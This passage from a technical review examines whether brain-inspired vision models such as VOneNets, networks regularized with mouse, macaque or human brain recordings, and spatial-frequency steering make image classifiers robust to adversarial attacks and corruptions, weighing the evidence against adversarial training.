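Without the noise, accuracy under attack drops to about 20.5%, only four points above an ordinary ResNet-50. But when Dapello and colleagues added the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, they got less than half of the VOneBlock's total improvement on attacked and corrupted images. The filters and the noise together improve accuracy by much more than the sum of their separate gains.

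Basing the filter settings on V1 measurements instead of drawing them uniformly made no difference to robustness against attack beyond the variation between training runs. The noise-free version also predicts V1 recordings about as well as the full version, but is 30 points less accurate under attack. So the correlation that prompted the project does not explain why the VOneBlock works, and Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship is "far from resolved".

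### Attacking a network that adds noise

Random noise can protect a network, but it can also merely hinder an attack in a way that a better attack would overcome. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient to decide whether to brighten or darken that pixel. In a VOneNet, the noise changes the gradient from run to run and can flip its sign. Suppose a pixel's gradient averages 1 across runs, with a standard deviation of 5. A single run gives the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging the gradient over 10 runs raises this to 74%, and averaging over 100 runs raises it to 98%. An attacker who relies on single runs might therefore miss a damaging change.

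Dapello and colleagues averaged the attack's gradient over 10 runs at every step, as Athalye and colleagues had done in 2018 to break an earlier noise-based defense. Averaging lowered the VOneNet's accuracy from 36.4% to 30.3% at a perturbation size of 1/255. Dapello and colleagues also used continuous noise instead of whole-number spike counts, which would have blocked the gradient.

In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), one of the paper's reviewers thought that 10 runs might be too few for so much noise. This reviewer was "very skeptical" at first because better attacks had defeated nearly all earlier defenses of this kind, and was also worried that the paper tested no attack other than PGD. In the final paper's wider search, using larger steps and 128 runs per step reduced accuracy at 1/255 from 29.15% to 26.0%. Increasing the number of steps to 1,000 lowered it by only about half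 a point. The reviewer accepted the additional tests but remained "somewhat skeptical", partly because nobody had explained why the VOneBlock should work.

Switching the noise off gives better evidence. A VOneNet trained with noise but attacked and tested without it gives the same output every time, so its gradients are exact and the attacker doesn't need to average over random ones. This noise-free network kept more than half of the gain in robustness. An attack that searches along the boundary between two labels produced nearly the same accuracies on it as PGD. Training with noise seems to have made the later layers more tolerant of small disturbances, and that part of the gain can't be an artifact of random gradients, though the rest might be.

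### AutoAttack and the VOne models

Hoak and colleagues planned to include seven VOne models in their survey of alignment and robustness, but dropped all seven because they were "not able to run on AutoAttack due to gradient alteration or ...". They suggest that earlier work may have overestimated the models' robustness.

That is a reason for doubt, since AutoAttack has exposed exaggerated results for many other defenses and these models have not passed it. But the exclusion doesn't show that the defense failed, because an attack that doesn't run can't reveal how many images the models would misclassify. The four attacks that Hoak and colleagues list make up AutoAttack's standard version, which is meant for models that give the same output every time, so noise could disrupt it even if the gradients were informative. The VOneNets also lack two common signs of gradient masking, since their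 accuracy falls to zero as the perturbation budget grows and PGD works better with more steps.

AutoAttack has another version that averages gradients, for models with random outputs. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2023) ran it on the VOneBlock, along with 20 steps of PGD that averaged 10 runs each. The tests used a small three-layer network on CIFAR-10, with the standard budget of 8/255. Su and Kempe also tried replacing the VOneBlock with a scattering transform, which splits an image into short wave patterns at several scales. It resembles a bank of Gabor filters but uses no measurements from brains.

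| Front end and noise | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock, neural noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| VOneBlock, no noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random fixed filters, neural noise | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Scattering transform, weak plain noise | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Scattering transform, stronger plain noise | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Scattering transform, no noise | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
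| None, adversarial training instead | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

AutoAttack is usually the harder test, but here it lowered the noisy networks' accuracy less than PGD did. Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so the lower figure is the better estimate. That figure is 9.5% for the VOneBlock, about the same as random guessing among ten classes, and 26.2% for adversarial training. Under AutoAttack alone, the VOneBlock would have scored slightly higher than adversarial training. Even if Hoak and colleagues had managed to run AutoAttack on the seven VOne models, the results might have overstated the models' robustness.

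The scattering transform with plain noise was more than twice as robust as the VOneBlock at a similar clean accuracy, so the protection doesn't require a model of V1. Su and Kempe also tested the VOneBlock with plain noise, and it had almost no accuracy under PGD. V1-like filters may need V1-like noise, but the difference could also come from the amount of noise, because the neural noise was much stronger. With the settings they report, its standard deviation is never below about 0.76, compared with 0.35 for the strongest plain noise they tried.

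These results are for a tiny network on tiny images, and the ImageNet models might do somewhat better against an equally thorough attack. But given these results and the 1.2% that Piper and colleagues found at 4/255, a VOneBlock alone is unlikely to give useful protection at standard budgets.

### More detailed models of early vision

Several later projects kept the V1 front end but turned from attacks to ordinary corruptions. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, compared filters drawn from V1 measurements with filters drawn uniformly from the same range. They removed the noise and used Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures. The uniform filters gave 8.72% lower accuracy on corrupted images, in relative terms, and did worse on all 15 kinds of corruption. The uniform version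 relied most on filters for very fine patterns, while the V1 version relied on somewhat coarser and larger ones. They ran no attacks, so the "necessary" in the title applies only to corruptions. In the earlier test by Dapello and colleagues, the V1 measurements helped slightly with corruptions but not with attacks.

In *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*, Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021) noticed that different versions of the VOneBlock are robust to different corruptions. They trained eight versions on Tiny ImageNet, including one without noise and one with only simple cells, and averaged their outputs. No single version beat an ordinary ResNet-18 on all of noise, blur, weather and digital distortions, but the combination did, with a relative gain of 38% overall and the same clean accuracy. It also beat a combination of eight identical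 VOneNets that differed only in their random starting weights, so the variety of front ends contributed to the gain. But every image has to go through eight networks. A single noise-free VOneNet trained to imitate the combination kept a 13% gain. They did not test attacks either, and their results suggest that robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks can conflict. Complex cells made the network more vulnerable to corruptions, whereas Dapello and colleagues had earlier found that they help against attacks.

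Before a signal reaches V1 it passes through the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added a stage that imitates both. It adjusts each part of the image for the average brightness around it and, in one of its four channels, for local contrast as well. Its filters compare a small central spot with a wider surrounding area:

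w(x, y) = exp[−(x² + y²)/r₁²] − k × exp[−(x² + y²)/r₂²]

Here r₁ is the radius of the center, r₂ the larger radius of the surround, and k the surround's relative strength. On Tiny ImageNet, adding this stage and a noise-free VOneBlock to ResNet-18 raised its accuracy on corrupted images by about 18% (relative), compared with about 10% for the VOneBlock alone. Accuracy on clean images fell by 4% (relative).

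The 2025 version by Piper and colleagues moved to full ImageNet, gave the new stage its own noise, and tested attacks with gradients averaged over 10 runs. Compared with their VOneNet, accuracy under attack rose from 30.4% to 38.8% at 1/255 and from 1.2% to 3.0% at 4/255. Clean accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.4%, five points below an ordinary ResNet-50. They did not use AutoAttack. They report that their network beats adversarial training when they average attacks, corruptions and changes of artistic style into one score. On attacks alone, adversarial training still did better, averaging 31.3% compared with 28.3%, even though half of the attack budgets were the very weak ones from the 2020 paper.

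Their ablations, tested only at those weak budgets, also count against the idea that robustness comes from resembling the brain. The full network averaged 53.8% accuracy under attack. Removing the pathway that imitates magnocellular cells, which carry coarse, colorless information, lowered the network's score for V1-like response properties from 0.826 to 0.763, but its accuracy was 54.0%. Removing the pathway for fine detail and color raised shape bias from 49% to 78% but lowered accuracy to 46.7%. With the VOneBlock removed, leaving only the retina and thalamus stage with its noise, the network still averaged 51.8%, slightly more than the VOneNet's 50.5%.

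## Training networks to match recorded brain activity

A fixed front end can imitate V1 because physiologists can describe V1 neurons with a formula. Nobody has a comparable formula for later areas such as IT, but researchers can record activity there and train a network to reproduce it. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* uses the name "neural regularization" for this approach, which adds a term to the training objective:

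total loss = classification loss + α × mismatch with brain responses

The mismatch measures how much the network's internal activity on a set of images differs from the brain's activity on the same images. The number α sets how much the mismatch counts in training. When α is zero, the network trains as usual. A very high α would make the network imitate the brain but label images less accurately.

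Neural regularization trains the network only on ordinary images, whereas adversarial training uses images altered by an attack. Any robustness gained from neural regularization must therefore be a byproduct of representing ordinary images as a brain does.

### Mouse visual cortex

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) used recordings from mouse V1. They chose mice because genetic tools allow recordings from about 8,000 neurons at once, although mice see less well than primates. Each mouse could run on a treadmill but had its head held still as it viewed 5,100 grayscale ImageNet photographs for half a second each. One hundred of the photographs appeared ten times, to show how consistently each neuron responded, and the rest appeared once.

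Li and colleagues compared the network with the mice through similarities between images, as in representational similarity analysis. Let rᵢ be the list of all neurons' responses to image i, with unreliable neurons scaled down, and let r̄ be the average over all images. The brain's similarity score for images i and j is:

Sᵢⱼ = (rᵢ − r̄) · (rⱼ − r̄) / (|rᵢ − r̄| × |rⱼ − r̄|)

The score is 1 if both images push the population's activity away from its average in the same direction, and −1 if they push it in opposite directions. The same formula, applied to the network's features, gives the network's score. The penalty for a pair of images is:

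mismatch = [arctanh(S of network) − arctanh(S of brain)]²

The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so equal gaps between the brain's score and the network's are penalized more there. If the brain's score is 0.1 and the network's is 0.15, the penalty is about 0.0026. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.95, the penalty is 0.129, about 50 times larger. No layer of a ResNet-18 obviously corresponds to V1, so the network's score is a weighted average over five layers, with weights learned in training. Nearly all the weight typically ended up on an early layer.

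A single presentation of an image gives a very noisy measurement of the neural response. For the repeated images, similarities between images computed from single trials had a correlation of only 0.39 with the averages over all trials. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict each neuron's response from the image, the mouse's pupil and its running speed, and used the predictions in place of the recordings. This raised the correlation with the averages to 0.73. The final target was a table of similarities for all pairs of the 5,000 images, averaged over eight recording sessions.

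The ResNet-18 learned to classify grayscale CIFAR-10 images while matching this table. With the strongest random noise added to the test images, it was about 50% accurate, compared with about 20% for a network trained without the penalty. Two controls helped less: a shuffled version of the mouse table, and similarities taken from a layer of VGG19, an ordinary trained network, after earlier work had found that layer to be especially like V1. So part of the gain comes from adding a constraint of almost any kind.

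The raw recordings did not give the same boost as the predicted responses. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute this to noise in the recordings. But the predictor is itself an artificial network, trained with strong penalties on complexity, and some of the boost may have come from its smoothness rather than from the mice's brain activity.

To measure adversarial robustness, Li and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify each of 1,000 test images, and used the median size as the score. They combined several attacks, including one that moves along the boundary between two labels. The network trained on mouse data was more robust than the one without the penalty, and the controls helped substantially less. However, a median distance doesn't convert into robust accuracy at a fixed maximum perturbation size, so the result can't be compared directly with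 those of the adversarially trained networks on RobustBench.

Later work raised more doubt about V1 data. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) describes a 2020 study in which Federer and colleagues trained an early layer of a small network to match recordings from macaque V1. This improved the network's accuracy and made it less sensitive to wrong labels in the training data. But they got comparable improvements from random numbers with similar statistics, and from real recordings paired with the wrong images, so those benefits, at least, didn't depend on what the neurons had responded to.

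### Macaque inferior temporal cortex

Inferior temporal (IT) cortex is a more promising target than V1 because its activity very accurately predicts how primates behave when they recognize objects. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) recorded IT activity with electrodes implanted in six rhesus macaques. They then fine-tuned every layer of a network so that its late-stage activity became more like the recordings while it kept its accuracy at recognizing objects.

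Jain and colleagues report that the network was CORnet-S, already trained on ImageNet, and that the monkeys saw computer-generated pictures of single objects from ten categories, such as bears, elephants and faces. The similarity measure was centered kernel alignment, which also starts from tables of similarities between images. It roughly correlates the network's whole table with the brain's, so a score of 1 means the two agree up to an overall scale.

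Dapello and colleagues produced many networks that varied in their similarity to IT. They measured this similarity on monkeys whose recordings were not used in training. This matters because a network could otherwise score well by fitting peculiarities of the individual animals it was trained on. Networks that were more similar to IT made errors more like people's and were more robust to attack.

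The improvement carried over to images of a different style, but not to object categories missing from the IT training set. This seriously limits its use as a defense, because a classifier for 1,000 categories might need recordings for most of them, and an attacker could concentrate on the rest. It also suggests that the network learned about those particular objects rather than acquiring a generally more primate-like way of seeing. Even a perfect copy of IT might not be enough, since *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) suggests that real IT neurons are not clearly more robust than units in adversarially trained networks.

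### Seven areas of the human brain

If robustness builds up along the ventral stream, a network trained to match a late area should be harder to attack than one trained to match an early area. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of functional MRI recordings of people looking at photographs. Functional MRI measures brain activity indirectly, in small cubes of tissue called voxels, which are 1.8 millimeters wide in this dataset.

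Shao and colleagues mainly used data from the volunteer with the cleanest signal, who had viewed 9,841 different photographs, most of them three times. They divided the visual cortex into seven areas. V1, V2 and V4 come early in visual processing, followed by VO and PHC on the underside of the brain and LO and TO on its side.

Nobody had scanned this person looking at ImageNet, so Shao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for each of the seven brain areas to predict the area's pattern of response to an image instead of a label. Each network learned from 8,859 of the photographs, and its predictions for the other 982 correlated with the real responses well above chance. They then froze the seven networks and could generate an approximate brain response to any image.

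Next they trained seven more ResNet-18 networks, one per area, to classify photographs in 50 ImageNet categories. Each had two output layers that shared all the earlier ones. The task head gave the label, and the neural head tried to reproduce the predictor's output:

total loss = classification loss + α × |neural head's output − predicted brain response|²

Both heads took the same features as input, so the penalty shaped the features that the task head used. Shao and colleagues removed the neural head before the attacks, so the finished network takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

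Under PGD, all seven guided networks were more robust than the controls, and robustness largely increased along the visual hierarchy. Guidance from V1 and V2 gave similar, modest gains. The gains were larger for V4, then for LO, VO and PHC, and largest for TO. The same order appeared under four other attacks, including AutoAttack. These networks add no random noise, so the standard version of AutoAttack is suitable for them, and gradient masking is a less likely explanation for the gains.

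The order also appeared on CIFAR-100, with smaller gains, and in scans of three other people. A follow-up, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), reports the comparison over five training runs per network, with little variation between runs.

Position in the hierarchy may not fully explain the ranking, though. TO had the cleanest brain signal and the most accurate predictor, which Shao and colleagues acknowledge could explain its lead. Its lead is also surprising because TO is best known for its sensitivity to motion, although it has some role in processing three-dimensional shape.

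### What the controls rule out

Guided networks differ from ordinary ones in several ways besides the brain data, so Shao and colleagues trained four control networks to separate the effects of these differences.

| Control | What the neural head learns to match | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | No neural head | Classification training alone is enough |
| Random | Output of an untrained predictor | Any additional head and penalty would help |
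| V1-shuffle | Predicted V1 response to a different image | Signals with the statistics of V1 activity would help |
| TO-shuffle | Predicted TO response to a different image | Signals with the statistics of TO activity would help |

All four were about equally easy to attack, so the benefit depends on pairing each image with the response to that image. This result differs from the work in which random numbers worked as well as V1 recordings.

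The shuffled controls are less informative than the random control. When the target is unrelated to the image, the neural head can do no better on average than to output the mean response every time. It can learn this without changing the shared features, so the penalty soon has little effect on the rest of the network. Consistent with this account, the internal representations of the two shuffled networks remained very similar to those of the network without a neural head. The random control's representations moved away from that network's, and it still gained no robustness.

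Unlike Li and colleagues' VGG19 control, none of the four controls used a target from a well-trained artificial network. A late brain area carries a lot of information about object identity, so matching it might help for the same reason that matching any informative target would. Training a ResNet-18 to match the features of an ordinary classifier would test this.

A gap in accuracy between networks trained on real and shuffled recordings can also mislead, because it can arise from shuffled data doing harm rather than real data helping. Jain and colleagues aligned three layers of CORnet-Z, a small relative of CORnet-S, with macaque recordings from V1, V4 and IT at the same time. They tested the network on 19 kinds of image corruption in CIFAR-100, but not on attacks. When they used a method that maximizes the correlation between network and brain activity, shuffling the recordings lowered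 accuracy on every corruption, but the network trained with the correct recordings was not significantly better than an ordinary network on any of them.

A different measure of mismatch gave significant gains on 4 of the 19 corruptions (contrast, saturation, fog and frost). Another gave a gain only on contrast and was unaffected by shuffling. The outcome appears to depend heavily on how researchers define "matching the brain". Shao and colleagues' main result avoids the problem of harmful controls, because their shuffled networks were about as robust as the network with no neural head.

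### Captions, smoothness and shape

If guidance improves the features, the benefit should carry over to other tasks. Shao and colleagues removed both heads, froze the remaining layers, and trained a separate network to write captions from the features. Under PGD, caption quality followed the same order of brain areas. The test photographs came from the collection that the volunteer had viewed in the scanner, so the result is stronger evidence of transfer to a new task than to new kinds of image.

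They also measured how sharply the loss changes near each photograph by searching a small neighborhood around it for the point where the loss has the largest gradient. The smoothness score is e^(−g), where g is the length of that gradient, so a length of 0.5 scores 0.61 and a length of 2 scores 0.14. Networks guided by later areas were smoother, except that V2 scored slightly below V1. Smoothness in this sense is nearly the same as robustness, since an attacker can't raise the loss much over a short distance if the slope is gentle everywhere.

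Shao and colleagues also trained five networks with different amounts of weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small and smooths the loss. These networks covered a similar range of smoothness to the guided ones. The researchers tested both groups on adversarial examples computed against the network with no neural head. At equal smoothness, the guided networks resisted these examples better, so guidance had apparently done something besides smoothing. But this is a weak attack, because a network can resist it simply by having different features from the network the attacker used. That doesn't protect it against an attacker who knows its own weights.

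Shape bias was also higher in networks guided by later areas than in the controls, where it was low. Weight decay did not produce a comparable change. The guided networks were thus more humanlike in behavior as well as in representation, but shape bias did not protect the networks trained on stylized images, so it probably doesn't explain the guided networks' robustness.

### How large the gain is

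Shao and colleagues report accuracy under attack relative to each network's accuracy on clean images:

score = 1 − |(attacked accuracy − clean accuracy) / clean accuracy|

When the attack lowers accuracy, the score is attacked accuracy divided by clean accuracy. A network that falls from 90% to 36% scores 0.4, and so does one that falls from 70% to 28%. The score is suitable for comparing brain areas, but it doesn't show any loss of clean accuracy or how many images a network would get right under attack. The 2026 follow-up summarizes robustness as the area under a curve of accuracy at seven attack budgets, from 1/255 to 7/255, which has the same drawback.

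One number in the follow-up does give an upper limit. To analyze attacks at 4/255, Shao and colleagues kept only the images that a network had classified correctly and then got wrong under PGD. Across the 11 networks, seven guided and four controls, there were on average 1,944.55 such images. The test set has 2,500, so the attack overturned a correct answer on about 78% of them. Suppose it had overturned all 2,500 for each of the controls. The seven guided networks would then have kept at most 35% on average:

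[11 × (2,500 − 1,944.55)] / (7 × 2,500) ≈ 0.349

The real average must be lower, because the controls don't classify every clean image correctly. The TO-guided network was presumably above the average, but by an unknown amount.

The best adversarially trained ResNet-50 on RobustBench has 34.96% robust accuracy at the same budget. It is a larger network, but it classifies images into 1,000 categories instead of 50 and was tested with stronger attacks than PGD alone. Brain guidance therefore looks considerably weaker than adversarial training. Training the same ResNet-18 adversarially on the same 50 categories would test this directly. In their 2024 experiments, Shao and colleagues used weight decay as the conventional method for comparison.

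The gain still appears real at a perturbation budget of 4/255, where many humanlike defenses provide almost no gain. The follow-up describes the differences between guided and control networks at this budget as prominent, while a VOneNet's accuracy is close to zero.

### Compact, well-separated categories

A revised version of the 2024 paper, *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), offers a geometric explanation. The brain's response to an image can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per voxel. The responses to all pictures of cats form a cloud of points, which neuroscientists call a category manifold. Recognition is easy if each cloud is small and a flat boundary can separate it from the others.

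The last layer of a classifier draws such boundaries. Suppose it decides between cat and dog by whether w · z + b is positive, where z is the list of features for an image. The distance from the image to the boundary is then:

d = |w · z + b| / |w|

An attack succeeds only if it can move the features by more than d. Suppose the centers of the cat and dog clouds are 10 units apart, with the boundary halfway between them. If each cloud has a radius of 2, the cat image closest to the boundary is 3 units from it, and an attack that can move the features by 4 units can make the network classify that image as a dog. If training shrinks the radius to 0.5, the closest cat image is 4.5 units away and the same attack fails.

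Shao and colleagues found that category manifolds become smaller and easier to separate along the human ventral stream. Guided networks inherited these properties, and how strongly they did so predicted how much robustness they gained. When the researchers trained networks with guidance from the category manifolds alone, the gains again increased from early areas to late ones.

That last experiment is the strongest evidence for the geometric account because it changes the geometry directly instead of relying on a correlation. However, it reproduced the pattern "qualitatively", so the ordering of the areas reappeared but the effect may have been smaller. The 2026 follow-up found that at most a small part of the gain comes from guidance making networks rely on the spatial frequencies that people use, which is the obvious rival explanation.

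The geometric account is also incomplete. Compact clouds of ordinary photographs give a large d, but they don't limit how far a small change in the pixels can move the features. If a network magnifies small changes strongly enough, wide gaps between categories won't protect it. The smoother loss of the guided networks suggests that they magnify changes less, but it isn't clear why matching brain responses to unaltered photographs would cause this.

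If robustness depends mostly on coarse geometry, brain data may be unnecessary. Engineers could in principle train a network to form small, well-separated clouds using category labels alone. Comparing such a network with one guided by human manifolds would show whether brain data adds anything beyond the labels.

### The cost of using brain data

Brain recordings are scarce compared with ordinary training images. Li and colleagues had 5,000 photographs for their similarity table, and Shao and colleagues had 8,859 for training their predictors, while ImageNet has about 1.3 million. Jain and colleagues used macaque responses to 7,250 images for V1, recorded from 166 neurons, and to 3,200 images for V4 and IT, with 168 recording sites in IT. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) proposes using brain data to train large general-purpose models, and suggests saving it for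 a few high-value steps because it is so limited. The proposal is theoretical and doesn't include a test against attacks.

Predictors extend the data to images without recordings, but a network guided by them learns from a model of the brain. It can't learn anything that the predictor missed, and it may copy the predictor's mistakes. This is a particular concern for images unlike those shown in the scanner. Shao and colleagues chose their 50 ImageNet categories to resemble the photographs that the volunteer had seen, which probably helped the predictors. The smaller gains on CIFAR-100's tiny pictures could partly reflect poorer predictions.

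Matching brain activity adds a moderate amount of computation. Li and colleagues found that neural regularization roughly doubled training time. Jain and colleagues reported that one pass through the training data took 14 seconds without brain data, 49 seconds when they aligned the network with one brain area and 77 seconds with three. These increases, of roughly 2 to 5.5 times, overlap with those from adversarial training, which multiplies training time by 3 to 30.

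The effect on clean accuracy seems to be small. Li and colleagues report a slight loss, and Dapello and colleagues designed their fine-tuning to preserve accuracy. Shao and colleagues tuned α to balance classification against matching the brain, but their score is normalized, so readers can't tell from it how much clean accuracy was lost, if any.

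## Steering networks toward the spatial frequencies people use

Brain data might make a network more robust by teaching it to rely on coarser patterns, which would be a simpler explanation than the geometry of its categories. If so, researchers wouldn't need to scan people's brains, because they can make a network depend on whichever frequencies they choose by altering its training images. Some favor the narrow middle band that people use to recognize objects, and others favor the lowest frequencies.

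In a standard image 224 pixels wide, a pattern with 28 cycles repeats every 8 pixels, and one with 56 cycles repeats every 4. The finest pattern, alternating light and dark pixels, has 112 cycles. A pattern with 3.5 cycles repeats every 64 pixels, which is enough to suggest a large dark shape but rarely enough to identify it. Each doubling of frequency is called an octave.

### The human channel

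Critical band masking shows which frequencies an observer needs by adding noise to one band at a time. Harvey Fletcher developed the method to study hearing, and Solomon and Pelli applied it to reading letters in 1994. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used it to compare 14 people with 76 neural networks. They converted 1,100 ImageNet photographs to grayscale and cut the contrast to 20% so that strong noise wouldn't push pixel values past black or white. They left some photographs without noise and added noise to the rest, in one of seven octave-wide bands and at one of four strengths. Each observer, human or network, chose among 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle.

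For each band, the researchers found the weakest noise that brought accuracy down to 50%. If weak noise is enough, the observer must depend on that band. They turned the thresholds into sensitivity scores, from 0 (even the strongest noise was not enough) to 4 (the weakest noise was enough), and fitted a bell curve:

sensitivity = A × exp[−(x − μ)² / (2σ²)]

Here x is the number of octaves above 1.75 cycles per image, A is the height of the peak, μ its position, and σ the spread. The bandwidth is the width of the curve at half its height, or 2σ√(ln 4). For people, μ was 4.5 and σ about 0.425, so the peak was at 1.75 × 2^4.5, or 39.6 cycles per image, and the bandwidth was 1.00 octave. This band, from 28 to 56 cycles per image, is the human channel. It is about as narrow as the channels earlier experiments had found for letters and striped patterns, which is surprising because objects in photographs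 vary so much in size.

All 76 networks had wider channels, ranging from 2.30 to 5.98 octaves. A four-octave channel with the same center would run from about 10 cycles per image to past the finest pattern the image can hold. Noise across most of that range harms the network but hardly affects people. Newer models also differ from people. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the vision-language models tested were less sensitive than people to faint low-frequency patterns.

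The human bandwidth of 1.00 octave is not precise to two decimal places. The fitted curve is at half its height in the bands centered on 28 and 56 cycles and almost zero in the other five, so two measurements largely determine its width. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted a curve to each person separately, the average bandwidth was 1.43 octaves, which is still narrower than any network's.

### Adversarial training widens the channel

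Subramanian and colleagues then found that the bandwidth, center and peak sensitivity of a network's channel together explained 51% of the variance in shape bias across the networks. Networks with narrower channels tended to have more shape bias. The same three properties explained 66% of the variance in robust accuracy among adversarially trained networks. The researchers suggest that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust.

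However, among the adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones had wider channels. Adversarial training, the defense that has held up best, makes networks less like people in this respect. Among the other networks, those with narrower channels tended to have higher robust accuracy, but most had very little robustness.

The 66% figure is weak evidence. It comes from at most ten versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in the strength of their adversarial training. With ten data points, three random predictors would explain a third of the variance on average. The attack was also unusually strong, with a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than six times the usual 4/255. When the researchers repeated the test at 4/255, the correlation between bandwidth and robustness in this group disappeared. They think the weaker attack barely separated the networks because even those with mild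 adversarial training could resist it.

The widening could have been an artifact of the low contrast. Adversarially trained networks recognize low-contrast images poorly, so a little noise at any frequency might push their accuracy below 50%. Gavrikov and Keuper corrected for this by comparing each network's accuracy with its own accuracy on low-contrast images without noise. They also tested 50,000 images under every noise condition, while Subramanian and colleagues had used about 30. The channel still widened, from 5.67 octaves for a standard ResNet-50 to 10.46 after adversarial training at 4/255. The test bands span only seven octaves, so a bandwidth of 10 means noise does similar damage at almost every frequency.

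None of the 48 networks had a bandwidth below 3.7 octaves, so correlations among them are weak evidence of how a network with a one-octave channel would behave. Testing that requires changing the frequencies a network uses.

### The case for low frequencies

In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li and several of the researchers who had trained networks on mouse recordings argued instead that the recordings had helped partly by making the networks depend on low frequencies. The smallest change to an image that would make a network give a particular wrong label averaged 3.09/255 for the mouse-guided network and 1.34/255 for an ordinary one.

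The researchers then broke these changes down by spatial frequency. An attacker who can change an image only slightly alters whatever the network is most sensitive to, so the frequencies of the changes indicate which ones matter to the network. In the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, half of the attack's power lay below about 10 cycles per image for the mouse-guided network, compared with 14 for the ordinary one.

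In a more direct test, the researchers made hybrid images by combining the low frequencies of one image, such as a ship, with the high frequencies of another, such as a frog. As they raised the dividing frequency, the hybrid contained more of the ship and less of the frog. The mouse-guided network needed less of the ship's detail before it became more likely to answer "ship" than "frog", crossing over at about 5.9 cycles per image, compared with about 8.4 for the ordinary network.

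Guidance from monkey V1 had a smaller effect. It raised the average smallest change needed to fool the network from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255, and the attack's frequencies hardly shifted. The researchers estimate that neurons in mouse V1 preferred about 2.7 cycles per image in these experiments, while those in monkey V1 preferred about 16.3. If the low-frequency account is right, guidance from mice may work better because their vision is blurrier, which would weaken the case for humanlike vision as a defense. This comparison is rough, though, because the networks, images and training methods also differed.

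If low frequencies are what help, blurring should work without any brain data. The researchers put a fixed blurring layer in front of a ResNet-18, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings:

w(Δx, Δy) = (1/Z) × exp[−(Δx² + Δy²) / (2σ²)]

Here Δx and Δy are the distances to a neighboring pixel, and Z makes the weights add up to 1. With σ at 1.5 pixels, a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels keeps half its strength, and one that repeats every 4 pixels keeps about 6%. The blur weakens the attacker's changes in the same way. The layer has a usable gradient, so PGD can optimize through it. On CIFAR-10, the blurred network kept a clean accuracy of about 90% and was more robust than ordinary networks to both attacks and corruptions. The researchers describe it as on par with other robust networks, which include some trained only to handle corruptions. Stronger blurring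 eventually lowered accuracy on corrupted images.

In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) measured which frequencies individual units prefer by showing networks 1,000 small striped patches and noting which stripe width made each unit respond most. Many units in ordinary networks preferred the finest stripes, at about 56 cycles per image, but few neurons in macaque V1 do. Robust networks had more units that preferred stripes at about 19 cycles per image, although many of their units still preferred the finest stripes. Across 40 networks, the correlation of robust accuracy with V1-like frequency preferences was 0.544, and its correlation with how well the network predicted V1 recordings was 0.772. The 14 robust networks had all been trained to resist attacks, and that training may explain both their robustness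 and their similarity to V1.

### Why low frequencies are not automatically safe

Attackers can use low frequencies too. Guo (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, reports that adversarial perturbations are abundant at low frequencies. A black-box attack that searches only there needs far fewer queries, and it might get past defenses that filter out fine detail. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) reports that low-frequency attacks worked better than unrestricted ones against adversarially trained ImageNet networks and the winning defenses from a 2017 competition. However, the perturbation budget was 16/255, which is large enough for people to see the changes.

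Results from CIFAR-10 may not apply to larger images either. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are most sensitive to changes at high frequencies and that adversarial training shifts this sensitivity toward low ones. Ordinary ImageNet networks are already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies. Low frequencies also carry more information in ImageNet. When Maiya and colleagues removed 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet. Li and colleagues likewise found that a simple contrast between low and high frequencies explained ImageNet networks less well.

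Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements can be used to check both accounts on ImageNet. Their low-frequency score is a network's average accuracy on images that contain only the lowest 10% to 40% of frequencies, divided by its clean accuracy.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Bandwidth (octaves) | Low-frequency score | Accuracy under PGD, 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.67 | 0.63 | 18.39% |
| AugMix | 4.74 | 0.74 | 30.96% |
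| DeepAugment and AugMix | 4.67 | 0.84 | 40.40% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 7.37 | 0.74 | 66.39% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 10.46 | 0.75 | 61.22% |

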